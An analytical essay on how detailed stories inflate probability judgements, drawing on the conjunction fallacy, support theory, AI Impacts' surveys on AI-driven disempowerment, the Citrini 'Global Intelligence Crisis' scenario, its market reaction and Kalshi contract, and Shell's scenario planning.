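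An adviser could adapt both changes to a story about AI by asking a reader to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many include a collapse in wages, how many include voters losing their influence, and how many include both. The reader would probably notice if the number for both was higher than the number for either event. This may work less well than it does with a health survey, because 100 men are easy to picture and most people have little idea what 100 different futures would look like. The exercise can also only help make the answers consistent with each other. A reader who answers 60 for lost influence and 50 for both has obeyed the conjunction rule, but could still be far too pessimistic about both numbers.

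### The meaning of "probable"

One objection, associated with the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, is that participants may not understand "probable" in its mathematical sense, since in everyday speech it can mean something like plausible or believable. Someone who reads it that way and finds the feminist bank teller a more believable description of Linda has given a reasonable answer to the question as they understood it. The success of the questions about 100 men fits this objection, because "how many" is harder to misunderstand.

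Tversky and Kahneman tested this idea with a game that did not mention probability. Students imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times. They chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in consecutive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so any rolls that win with the longer also win with the shorter. But the extra green makes the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money preferred it.

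The same method gave a less clear result for Linda. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the longer one, which was the worse bet, compared with 85% who had called it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman think the bet made people consider when each choice would pay off. It may also have removed a misunderstanding about the word "probable", and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

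The objection that people take "probable" to mean "believable" is weaker for the forecasts. The professionals in Istanbul answered on a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, and a percentage is an odd way to say that a story is believable. The objection applies more strongly to informal reactions to stories about AI. A reader who calls a detailed scenario "more likely" than a bare warning may only mean that they now see how it could happen. Asking them for a number would often reveal this.

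### Conversational inference

People also draw conclusions from the way a question is asked. If one statement describes Linda as a bank teller and another as a feminist bank teller, a participant could take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. Ranking the second statement as more probable would then be consistent with the rules of probability.

Tversky and Kahneman used the wording "whether or not" to exclude this reading, and the share of errors fell to 57%. They concede that some students may have taken even this phrase as a hint that Linda leans weakly towards feminism. Their evidence from the doctors is stronger. When they asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, and only two had taken it to be the only one. The forecasts avoid the problem because the people who estimated the chance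 of a diplomatic break did not see the version with an invasion, so they had no reason to think the question excluded one.

A related explanation is that a helpful speaker tries to be informative as well as correct. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to come true than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful. If someone asks what Linda is doing these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" is a better answer than "she's a bank teller", because it is much more informative and may be only slightly less probable. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this preference may make the error easier to commit, but they argue that it doesn't explain the whole effect, because people make the same error when they bet or estimate percentages.

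This account fits scenario writers better than it fits people who estimate probabilities. A writer who describes which taxes disappear and which officials stop answering letters tells readers more than one who warns that people may lose influence. The writer can reasonably accept a lower probability in exchange for that detail, as long as readers know about the trade-off.

### Noise in judgement

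Another explanation, associated with Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, is that people may reason roughly in line with probability theory but make random errors when they estimate. Suppose someone's estimates average 50% for an outcome and 45% for a particular path to it, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They will rate the path as more likely than the outcome about 36% of the time. If their estimates for the path average only 30%, this reversal will happen about 8% of the time.

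Noise of this kind probably helps explain many conjunction errors. Some of these errors may be harmless, because reversals are most common when the two probabilities are close together. For example, a reader might be almost sure that voters will lose influence if wages collapse and keep it otherwise. For that reader, "wages collapse and voters lose influence" is almost as likely as "voters lose influence", so confusing the two does little harm.

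However, random errors that are equally likely to go up or down cannot cause reversals more than half of the time, and 85% of students chose the longer statement about Linda. Such errors also tend to cancel out in an average, yet the average estimate for the invasion and the diplomatic break together was more than three times the estimate for the break alone. Uneven errors could raise the average, because an estimate near zero has more room to err upwards than downwards. If longer descriptions cause larger errors, their average estimates could rise above those for shorter ones. But this account would need to explain why longer descriptions cause larger errors, and also the fall from 58% to 29% when the researchers gave the heart attack and the age to different men.

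### Learning from the added detail

The objection most relevant to stories of decline is that an added detail may alert people to a path they had overlooked. A forecaster who had not considered a Soviet invasion of Poland might have thought a complete break in relations almost impossible. After reading about that possibility, they could rightly give the invasion and the break together a higher probability than they had earlier given the break alone, as long as they also raised the probability of the break to at least the same level.

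The Istanbul experiment cannot rule this out, because nobody there judged both versions. Each forecaster may have been consistent even though the two groups' averages were not. One average may have been too high, or the other too low. Tversky and Kahneman write that people overestimate the probability of outcomes that come easily to mind, underestimate the probability of outcomes that do not, or do both. They also call the California earthquake a "reminder" that a flood could have such a cause. The oil forecasts fit this description too. The added cause had a smaller effect there than in the forecasts about diplomatic relations, and the researchers suggest this is because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices.

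A third group could have helped settle the matter by estimating the probability of a break in relations for any reason, after reading that a Soviet invasion of Poland was one possible cause. If their average had stayed near 0.14%, the detailed version must have inflated the estimates in the original experiment. If it had risen to 0.47% or more, the original forecasters' answers could have been consistent, although a vivid cause might still have led them to overestimate the probability of a break.

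Learning cannot explain the results of the Linda and heart-attack problems, because people saw both statements at once and still chose the longer one. These experiments show that a detail can mislead people even when they have the same information about both claims. But someone who reads a story of slow decline sees only one version, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, so a higher estimate of disempowerment afterwards is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

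### A test on AI researchers

A series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts accidentally tested for the fallacy among people who know the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one set of questions, the group asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions named different causes or time limits, and each respondent saw at most one of them.

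| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a disaster caused by advances in AI, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. However, the median answer to the question about loss of control was twice as high as the median answer to the general question.

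The doubling exaggerates the difference, because many people answer such questions with round numbers, and a small shift in opinion can then move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who answered at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the questions, so the wording changed that share by about ten percentage points at most. The means differ by 3.2 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the means. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.2 points, and if the wording had no effect, a gap of at least 3.2 points in either direction would appear less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had produced the same medians from much smaller groups, with 149 people answering the general question and 162 the question about loss of control. The means then differed by 4.8 points, but the standard error was about 2.7, so that survey alone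 could not rule out chance. Katja Grace, who led the survey, called the result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). She suggested that it might have arisen because different people answered each question and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. This was a reasonable explanation for the 2022 figures, but the larger groups of 2023 make it less convincing.

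The effect is also much weaker than in the Istanbul experiment, where adding an invasion more than tripled the forecasters' average. Naming a cause in the survey question raised the mean by about a fifth. However, the survey question contains very little story. It refers to loss of control without explaining how this would happen or giving a sequence of events.

The question with a time limit also describes a narrower possibility than the general question, but its mean was 1.8 points lower, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. A limit of 100 years adds a detail without offering a cause, so the survey fits the idea that people raise their estimates only when an added detail explains the outcome. The support is weak because a gap of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance and the researchers did not design the questions to test this idea. A reader commenting on *ai impacts survey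 december 2023 edition* thought the time limit explained some of the differences between the survey's answers, but found it far-fetched that much of the danger lies more than a century away.

We cannot tell from the survey why naming loss of control had this effect. Some respondents may have estimated how probable a catastrophe would be if people could not control AI, and given too little weight to the chance that they can. Others may have learned something from the question, as in the previous objection, because it drew their attention to a danger they would have overlooked if asked about AI in general. A few may also have seen a failure of control as a human failing rather than an effect of AI advances, in which case they did not regard one possibility as part of the other.

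Another question in the survey asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad effect. The mean for extremely bad effects was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment in the general question. The two answers are not strictly inconsistent, since less capable AI might cause a catastrophe and some people may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. Still, the gap is more than twice as large as the one that comes from naming loss of control. The format may explain part of it, because respondents dividing 100% among several outcomes must take any extra probability for a bad outcome away from the others.

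Questions about timing produced even larger differences. Respondents who named the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of existing implied a wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting advanced AI, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

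Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined to take part in the survey because he thought that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe that AI threatens human existence. If he is right, the questions may have raised all the estimates of catastrophe. Since the general question and the one about loss of control both ask about extinction, his criticism does not explain the difference between their answers, but it is a reason to trust that difference more than the estimates themselves.

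AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The mean across all three questions was 18.2%, from 1,489 respondents. These figures do not show whether naming loss of control still raised the answers. The general question now has the same median that the loss-of-control question had in 2022 and 2023, so the old gap could persist only if the loss-of-control median had also risen. The two means are nearly equal, but a lower mean for the question limited to 100 years could offset a higher one for loss of control. In 2023, the two means were also within half a point of each other, even though the means for the individual questions differed by up to five points.

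## How imagining an outcome or reading a coherent story changes belief

Someone who breaks the conjunction rule misjudges which of two claims is more probable. A story can also make a single claim seem more probable just because the reader has spent time thinking about it.

### Imagining and explaining

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Imagining a result gives no evidence about the real one, so better information cannot explain the difference. Carter did win, but it was only by luck that the students who had imagined his victory made the better forecast.

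In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the prestigious games that end the season. The two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. Asking some participants in both experiments to explain the event they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people treat this ease as a sign of likelihood, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

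The football result suggests that imagining an outcome may have less effect when the outcome builds up gradually. A fan can picture an invitation as a single event, but a season's record accumulates over months, as slow decline would over decades. Imagining a story of decline might therefore raise a reader's estimate of a crash or a wave of layoffs more than their estimate of how far wages will fall. This guess has weak support, since it rests on one missing effect in one experiment.

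In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of studies like Carroll's, the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He offered a different reason for this effect. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it does happen, then check how well this assumption fits what they know. The assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, and they give alternatives less attention than they deserve. On this account, any task that makes people temporarily treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, including reading a history written from the future.

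Participants in these studies mostly did the imagining or explaining themselves, and a reader of someone else's story may do less of either. But Hirt and a co-author, summarising the research, write that merely giving people a future event to think about makes it seem more likely to them. Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

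### Unpacking a possibility into cases

A writer can also raise the estimate for a general danger by listing the ways it could happen. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

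P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Naming the cases that A contains reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, so the support for the named cases together is usually greater than s(A). In one experiment, people's estimates of the probability that a death had natural causes were lower than the combined estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, although these cover the same deaths.

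Suppose a reader assigns a support of 2 to the claim "people permanently lose control of their societies" and a support of 8 to the claim that they keep control. The reader therefore judges the loss of control to be 20% likely. A writer then describes how people could lose control through the economy, the state and culture, and the three cases have a combined support of 4. The estimate rises to 4/12, or 33%, although the reader may have learned no new facts. If someone next lists ways people could keep control, and the support for that side rises from 8 to 12, the estimate falls to 25%.

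Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy because it concerns several cases of one outcome, and an outcome is at least as probable as all its separate cases together. The mistake shows when someone's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three futures must happen, and each has a support of 3 when named. A person judging the first future compares it with "anything else", a vague description that might have a support of only 4 instead of 6. They give the first future a probability of 3/7, or 43%. If they judge the other two the same way, the three probabilities add up to 129%.

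Political experts make this mistake too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that after experts worked through scenarios for a country's future, their probabilities for the alternatives summed to more than one. The exercise inflated estimates most among the experts he calls foxes, flexible thinkers who drew on many ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters, probably because they could see how almost any of the scenarios might happen. A fair-minded reader who takes every story about slow decline seriously may likewise overestimate the probability of all of them.

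### Coherence and the juror's story

Jurors hear evidence in pieces, often out of order, and have to decide what happened. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors do this by arranging the evidence into a story with motives, actions and consequences, and choosing the verdict that fits the story best. In their experiments, mock jurors heard the same evidence in different orders, and the order affected the verdict. They were more likely to convict when they heard the prosecution's evidence in the order of the events and the defence's evidence witness by witness than when the two arrangements were swapped.

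Tešić and Hahn cite this work and Koehler's review as part of a consistent finding that people become more confident in a claim when they have an explanation for it. This added confidence can be reasonable in a trial. If the prosecution's account is true, its parts should fit together, so a gap or a contradiction counts against it. A juror can also check the account against evidence the prosecution did not invent, such as fingerprints and receipts.

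A story about 2050 contains no such evidence. Its author chooses the events and can make them fit together, so their coherence mostly reflects the author's skill. Coherence still matters, because a story that contradicts itself cannot come true. It can also reveal a connection between steps that makes each one more probable given the others, as in the eight-step story with a shared cause. But readers who trust a coherent forecast as much as a coherent reconstruction are treating invented events as evidence.

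### When imagining corrects a mistake

These effects raise probability estimates, which can improve an estimate that was too low. People probably underestimate slow AI-driven decline, because they judge likelihood by the cases they remember and nobody remembers one. If the correct probability of a scenario is 5%, a vivid story that moves a reader from 0.5% to 8% overshoots but still brings the reader closer to the correct figure. A reader who started at 5% and moves to 12% ends up with a worse forecast.

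If, as Koehler suggests, imagining one outcome draws attention away from the alternatives, readers should imagine those in similar detail too. Someone who has read a story in which governments stop needing taxpayers could write one in which voters pass laws to prevent this while they still can. Psychologists have tested versions of this technique, and planners who write several scenarios do something similar. But Tetlock's results show that readers may raise the probability of each story they add without lowering the probabilities of the others. They therefore also have to make the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, which forces them to decide which story's probability to lower when they raise another's.

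### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

In February 2026, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", reached a large audience of people with money at stake. Citrini, a small investment research firm, based this story of economic decline on an idea by the investor Alap Shah. In the preface, the firm calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is written as a memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on two years of crisis.

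In the memo, AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025. During 2026, companies realise they could build their own versions of the software they rent, and they demand discounts. The software firm ServiceNow loses further revenue because it charges per user and its customers are laying off staff. It cuts 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. Other threatened companies do the same. Each cut makes sense for the company making it, but workers who lose good salaries spend less, which weakens the companies that sell to them and leads to more cuts. Citrini Research calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake".

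By early 2027, ordinary people have AI agents that compare prices and cancel unused subscriptions without waiting for instructions. Businesses that profited from customers' habits and impatience lose their margins. The agents also avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in digital currency, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. White-collar workers, who make up half of employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, move into delivery and driving jobs and push down wages there. A former product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber.

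The crisis then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans that assumed their customers would keep renewing. Much of the money behind those loans came from life insurance and annuity customers, so regulators intervene, insurers have to raise capital or sell assets, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen 38% from its peak, and labour's share of the economy has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Federal revenue is 12% below projections because the government mainly taxes work. Politicians argue about how to respond, and the memo leaves open whether the $13 trillion mortgage market will fail next.

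This story is faster than those by Christiano and by Kulveit and colleagues, and people in it have not permanently lost control of anything. But as in Kulveit and colleagues' account, income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and a state that relied on taxing work loses its revenue.

The essay's form suits the effects psychologists have found. It is written as a memo from 2028, so the reader has to assume that the crisis has happened and then follow an explanation of how, which is the mental exercise in Koehler's review. Invented headlines name Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times* and give exact figures, such as 487,000 new jobless claims in a week. The narrator recalls the main objection, that new technology has always created new jobs, as the popular view that turned out to be wrong. Each of these details makes the full story easier to picture but less probable.

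The label in the preface may have done little to counter this. Imagining an election result affected the predictions of Carroll's students even though they knew they were only imagining it. The authors also mixed scenario and forecast. In the closing lines, they write that they are certain some of these scenarios "won't materialize", but they predict with equal certainty that machine intelligence will keep accelerating. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, acknowledged that the future in the essay was hypothetical but also wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit".

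### The fall in share prices

The essay appeared on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. Some stocks fell much more. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, American Express fell 7.2%, Capital One 8.8%, the investment firm KKR 8.9% and IBM 13.1%.

Many people blamed the essay. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote at midday that the essay was the reputed immediate cause of the market's fall, and that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and risen briefly before falling. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Media historians have since argued that newspapers exaggerated that panic. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested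 more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction.

There was plenty of other news, and the Associated Press report that PBS (2026) carried put tariffs first. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's import taxes. He responded with a global tariff of 10%, then raised it to 15% on Saturday. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) adds that the European Parliament paused its approval of a trade deal with the United States. IBM's shares fell after news that Anthropic's AI system Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language. Investment firms were already under pressure because one of them, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

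Investors had also been selling such shares before the essay existed. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, while shares in companies that AI might harm dropped. The index fell less on 23 February. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that so many investors had bet on AI going well that any credible alternative story could start a sell-off.

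The fall in card company shares is the best evidence that the essay itself had some effect. The essay lists American Express and Capital One among the losers, and market reports attributed their falls to the fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners, which is one of the essay's main arguments. Tariffs are a poor explanation for why these shares fell so much further than the rest of the market.

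Even if the essay caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, investors need not have believed it. For a shareholder who cares only about average returns, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the probability of a 38% crash, say from 2% to 4.6%, would justify a price 1% lower. Some investors may have thought the story was nonsense but sold because they expected others to sell.

### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

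On 24 February Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, titled *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of the labour market from a hypothetical scenario when economists struggle to forecast job growth two months ahead. Lichtenberg sets out Flight's main arguments.

Flight began with current data, noting that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that a survey showed stable daily use of AI at work. These figures are evidence against the essay's first step, in which AI layoffs begin in early 2026. They have little bearing on the later steps, and Citrini Research wrote that the feedback loops had not yet started.

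He also disputed the feedback loop. He argued that if companies tried to replace office workers very quickly, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper. This objection is stronger because most of the story depends on nothing slowing the loop. It is unclear how soon higher prices would slow it. In the essay, a $200-a-month AI agent does the job of the $180,000 product manager, so computing would have to become 75 times more expensive before the manager was cheaper. But the $200 is Citrini's assumption, and an agent that could do the whole job might cost much more to run.

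Flight's third argument was that when a technology lowers costs, prices fall and customers can buy more, while the profits go to people who spend, invest or pay tax on them. He argued that the crisis requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their gains. The most extreme version would require that, but a recession could begin with less, for example if owners spent a smaller share of each extra dollar than the workers who used to earn it, and governments and central banks failed to make up the difference.

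Finally, he appealed to history. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach most of their users. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week. Productivity grew as he expected, but people kept working longer hours than that because they found new things to want. Lichtenberg counters with the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s.

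That exchange matters more for slow decline than the argument about 2028 does. Slow adoption makes a crash within two years less likely, but labour could still lose its share of income over several decades. A reader persuaded by Flight should lower the probability they give Citrini's path, but may have little reason to change the probability they give the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The Kalshi contract

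On 25 February the prediction market Kalshi opened trading on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen. A "yes" contract pays $1 if official releases before July 2028 show that at least three of five conditions were met, so a price of 31 cents implies a probability of roughly 31%.

| Measure | Condition in the contract | Situation in the essay, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | Above 10% | 10.2% |
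| S&P 500 | More than 30% below its close when the contract was issued | 38% below its October 2026 peak of about 8,000 |
| Zillow's index of home values | Down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix | Down 11% in San Francisco |
| Labour's share of national income | Below 50% in any quarter | 46% |
| Consumer prices | Lower than a year earlier | Fear of falling prices, but no figure |

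The future described in the essay would narrowly satisfy the contract. Unemployment, home values and the labour share all qualify, but the unemployment figure is released on the last eligible day. The fall in share prices might not qualify, because the essay measures it from a peak reached after the contract begins.

Kalshi reported in March that the price had risen from about 10% to over 30%. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a page that lists the contract and its rules, gives 31%. Octagon AI, which publishes automated analyses of prediction markets, gives a range of 26% to 32% on one page and about 23% on another. The sources disagree far more about trading volume. Octagon AI counts 15,979 contracts, which could pay out less than $16,000 in total, whereas Kalshi reported trades worth more than $14 million by March. Kalshi runs the exchange, so its figure is better. Octagon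 AI's price history starts in May, so its count may cover only part of the contract's life. The claim that few people trade this contract therefore looks wrong.

Kalshi's article takes the price as a sign that the threat is "more plausible than some may think". The contract is narrower than the essay because it would pay nothing for a similar crisis in 2029, but it is also broader because it doesn't mention AI. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 would have met its conditions for shares, home values and consumer prices. Traders who expect an ordinary crash therefore have reason to buy the contract even if they consider Citrini's reasoning worthless. Other Kalshi prices suggest that many traders were pessimistic about the economy in general. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reports a 45% chance of a recession in 2027 and a 47% chance that unemployment goes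 above 9% before 2030.

If the contract's price of 31% is a fair estimate of the chance that it pays out, the essay's story is at most 31% likely, because any future that closely matches the essay also satisfies the contract. The story's probability should be well below that, since the contract could pay out in many other ways.

The price is also an imperfect estimate. Buyers tie up their money for as long as two years, which lowers what they will pay. But someone who would lose a job or savings in a crash might pay more than the contract is worth on average, as people do for insurance.

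The price is even weaker evidence of how the essay changed its readers' beliefs. Trading began three days after publication, so there is no earlier price for comparison. Traders are not a sample of readers, and some may never have opened the essay. The price may have risen from 10% to over 30% because the story persuaded more people, because new economic data worried them, or because the first few trades set a poor starting price. To test the essay's effect more directly, researchers could randomly assign half of a large group to read the essay and the other half to read a dry list of the same arguments and statistics, then ask everyone how likely unemployment is to exceed 10% by a given date. If the essay's readers gave a higher average estimate, the difference would measure how much the storytelling added.

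## Intuitive logics and the case for plausibility without probability

Kalshi's traders put a price on Citrini's story, and that price implies a probability. Planners of the intuitive logics school think scenarios should not be given probabilities. They write several plausible stories about one question and ask managers to prepare for all of them. Their method and many of their arguments come from the oil company Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack directed the scenario work in the 1970s.

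### The method step by step

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, divide the method into eight stages. First, a team agrees on an issue and a time horizon. A team worried about slow decline might ask how much influence citizens will have over their government in 2050. Second, the team lists driving forces, which are developments that could affect the answer, such as the price of AI labour, tax law, the ownership of computing power and trust in elections. Third, it groups related forces into clusters and works out how the forces in each cluster affect one another. Fourth, it describes two extreme but plausible ways each cluster could turn out.

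The team next picks the two clusters that combine the largest effect on the issue with the greatest uncertainty. Planners often call these the critical uncertainties. For example, they might be how much paid work AI does and who receives the income from AI. Each has two possible outcomes, so combining them gives four futures. The team outlines each future, then writes it up as a story with key events, their order and the reasons for them.

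| | A few owners receive the income from AI | Most households receive income from AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI does little paid work | Most people live on wages, and a few AI companies become very rich | Most people live on wages and own a small stake in AI |
| AI does nearly all paid work | Most people live on state payments, and governments depend on a few taxpayers | Most people live on their own capital income and still pay most of the taxes |

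Many teams also choose signposts, which are observable signs that one of the futures is arriving. For example, if the share of tax revenue from wages fell steadily while households paid no more tax on other income, that would suggest governments were coming to depend on a few taxpayers.

The team assigned no probabilities to the four stories, but it still judged likelihood. In the fourth stage it left out any outcome that seemed too far-fetched, and it chose its two uncertainties partly because it could not predict how they would turn out.

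### Pierre Wack at Shell

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios to planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, using them to show the US Air Force different paths to a nuclear war. Millett writes that Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric later changed the meaning of the word. Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, whereas theirs were alternative end states, regardless of how the world reached them. Wack's team did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Wilson's team assigned rough ones, but Wilson later abandoned the practice.

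In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls trying a grid like the one above at Shell's French subsidiary in 1970. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil market. He found the result of little use, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice. A later set of four scenarios for Shell's top managers was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but it also led to no decisions.

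He learned from the failures to look for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences are still to come. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood some days later. Wack's team looked for the equivalent in oil by studying what each producing country wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within several years, which gave it a reason to raise prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Meanwhile the United States, Western Europe and Japan needed more imports every year.

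In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, an interruption of supply came in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the B family, enough energy somehow remained available. One of the B scenarios needed what the planners called three miracles. The first was that every oil province would yield the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so, but only a very small chance that all of them would. With three provinces whose prospects were independent, for example, the chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The second miracle was that producing countries would gladly exhaust their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that no war, accident or sudden rise in demand would ever require spare capacity. Wack used the conjunction rule to discredit the future Shell's managers were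 counting on.

The presentation impressed the managers, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers saw the world, not just give them a good document. His 1973 scenarios dropped the B family and treated a sharp rise in oil prices as certain, with only its timing and size in doubt. After the oil embargo began that October, any remaining doubts among the managers soon disappeared.

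This is one success, told by the man who ran the department, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. It also fits poorly with how others describe Shell's approach. Harvard Business Review (2013) writes that Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future", and Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, distinguish scenarios from projections and predictions. Yet Wack called the A family the most likely outcome and wrote of the 1973 disruption that "we knew it would happen". His scenarios contained a confident forecast, even without percentages. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* complains of "infertile distinctions" in the field, and the distinction between planners who judge likelihood and planners who do not looks like one of them.

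### Reasons for refusing probabilities

Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, argues that probabilities based on observed frequencies have well-known drawbacks for thinking about the future. Each future happens only once, and no earlier society has handed its work to AI, so there are no past cases to count. The usual reply is that a probability can express a degree of belief, which needs no frequencies. Every oil province is also unique, yet Shell's staff estimated a 30% chance for each. Wack explained that managers coped with such risks, but not with his early scenarios, because in exploration they had theories, geological data and similar rock formations to compare. Planners lack this kind of organised knowledge about distant futures, though to varying degrees. An economist may have decent grounds for estimating the probability that wages fall within five years, but hardly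 any for estimating the probability that voters have lost control of policy by 2080.

Another difficulty is that assigning probabilities requires a complete list of outcomes. Courts sometimes have one. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) describe a case about whether a mother had turned off the oxygen supply to her seriously ill daughter. The parties agreed that there were only three possible explanations, and the judge gave them probabilities that added up to 1. Nobody can list every possible story about 2050. A forecaster can add a category for everything else, but Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that admitting to unknown possibilities does not stop them from surprising us. This is a good reason to keep looking for new stories but a weaker reason to reject probabilities, because any outcome either happens or doesn't,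 and those two possibilities make a complete list. Someone can estimate the probability that voters will have lost control by 2050 without listing every way it could happen, although overlooking one may make the estimate too low.

Planners also fear that readers who see "60%" beside one story will ignore the others, including an unlikely one that would do far more harm. A colleague recalled Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that readers supply their own. In more than 100 scenario projects, Millett found that teams and executives drifted towards the scenarios they considered "most interesting", which typically reflected corporate culture and wishful thinking. Stated probabilities forced them to examine likely futures that they disliked. This is Millett's impression rather than a measurement, and he spent much of his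 career on a method that uses probabilities. But Shell's experience is consistent with it. Its managers received no percentages in 1972, and most decision centres carried on much as before. They may have had other reasons, but many managers probably still thought the future they had previously expected was the likely one.

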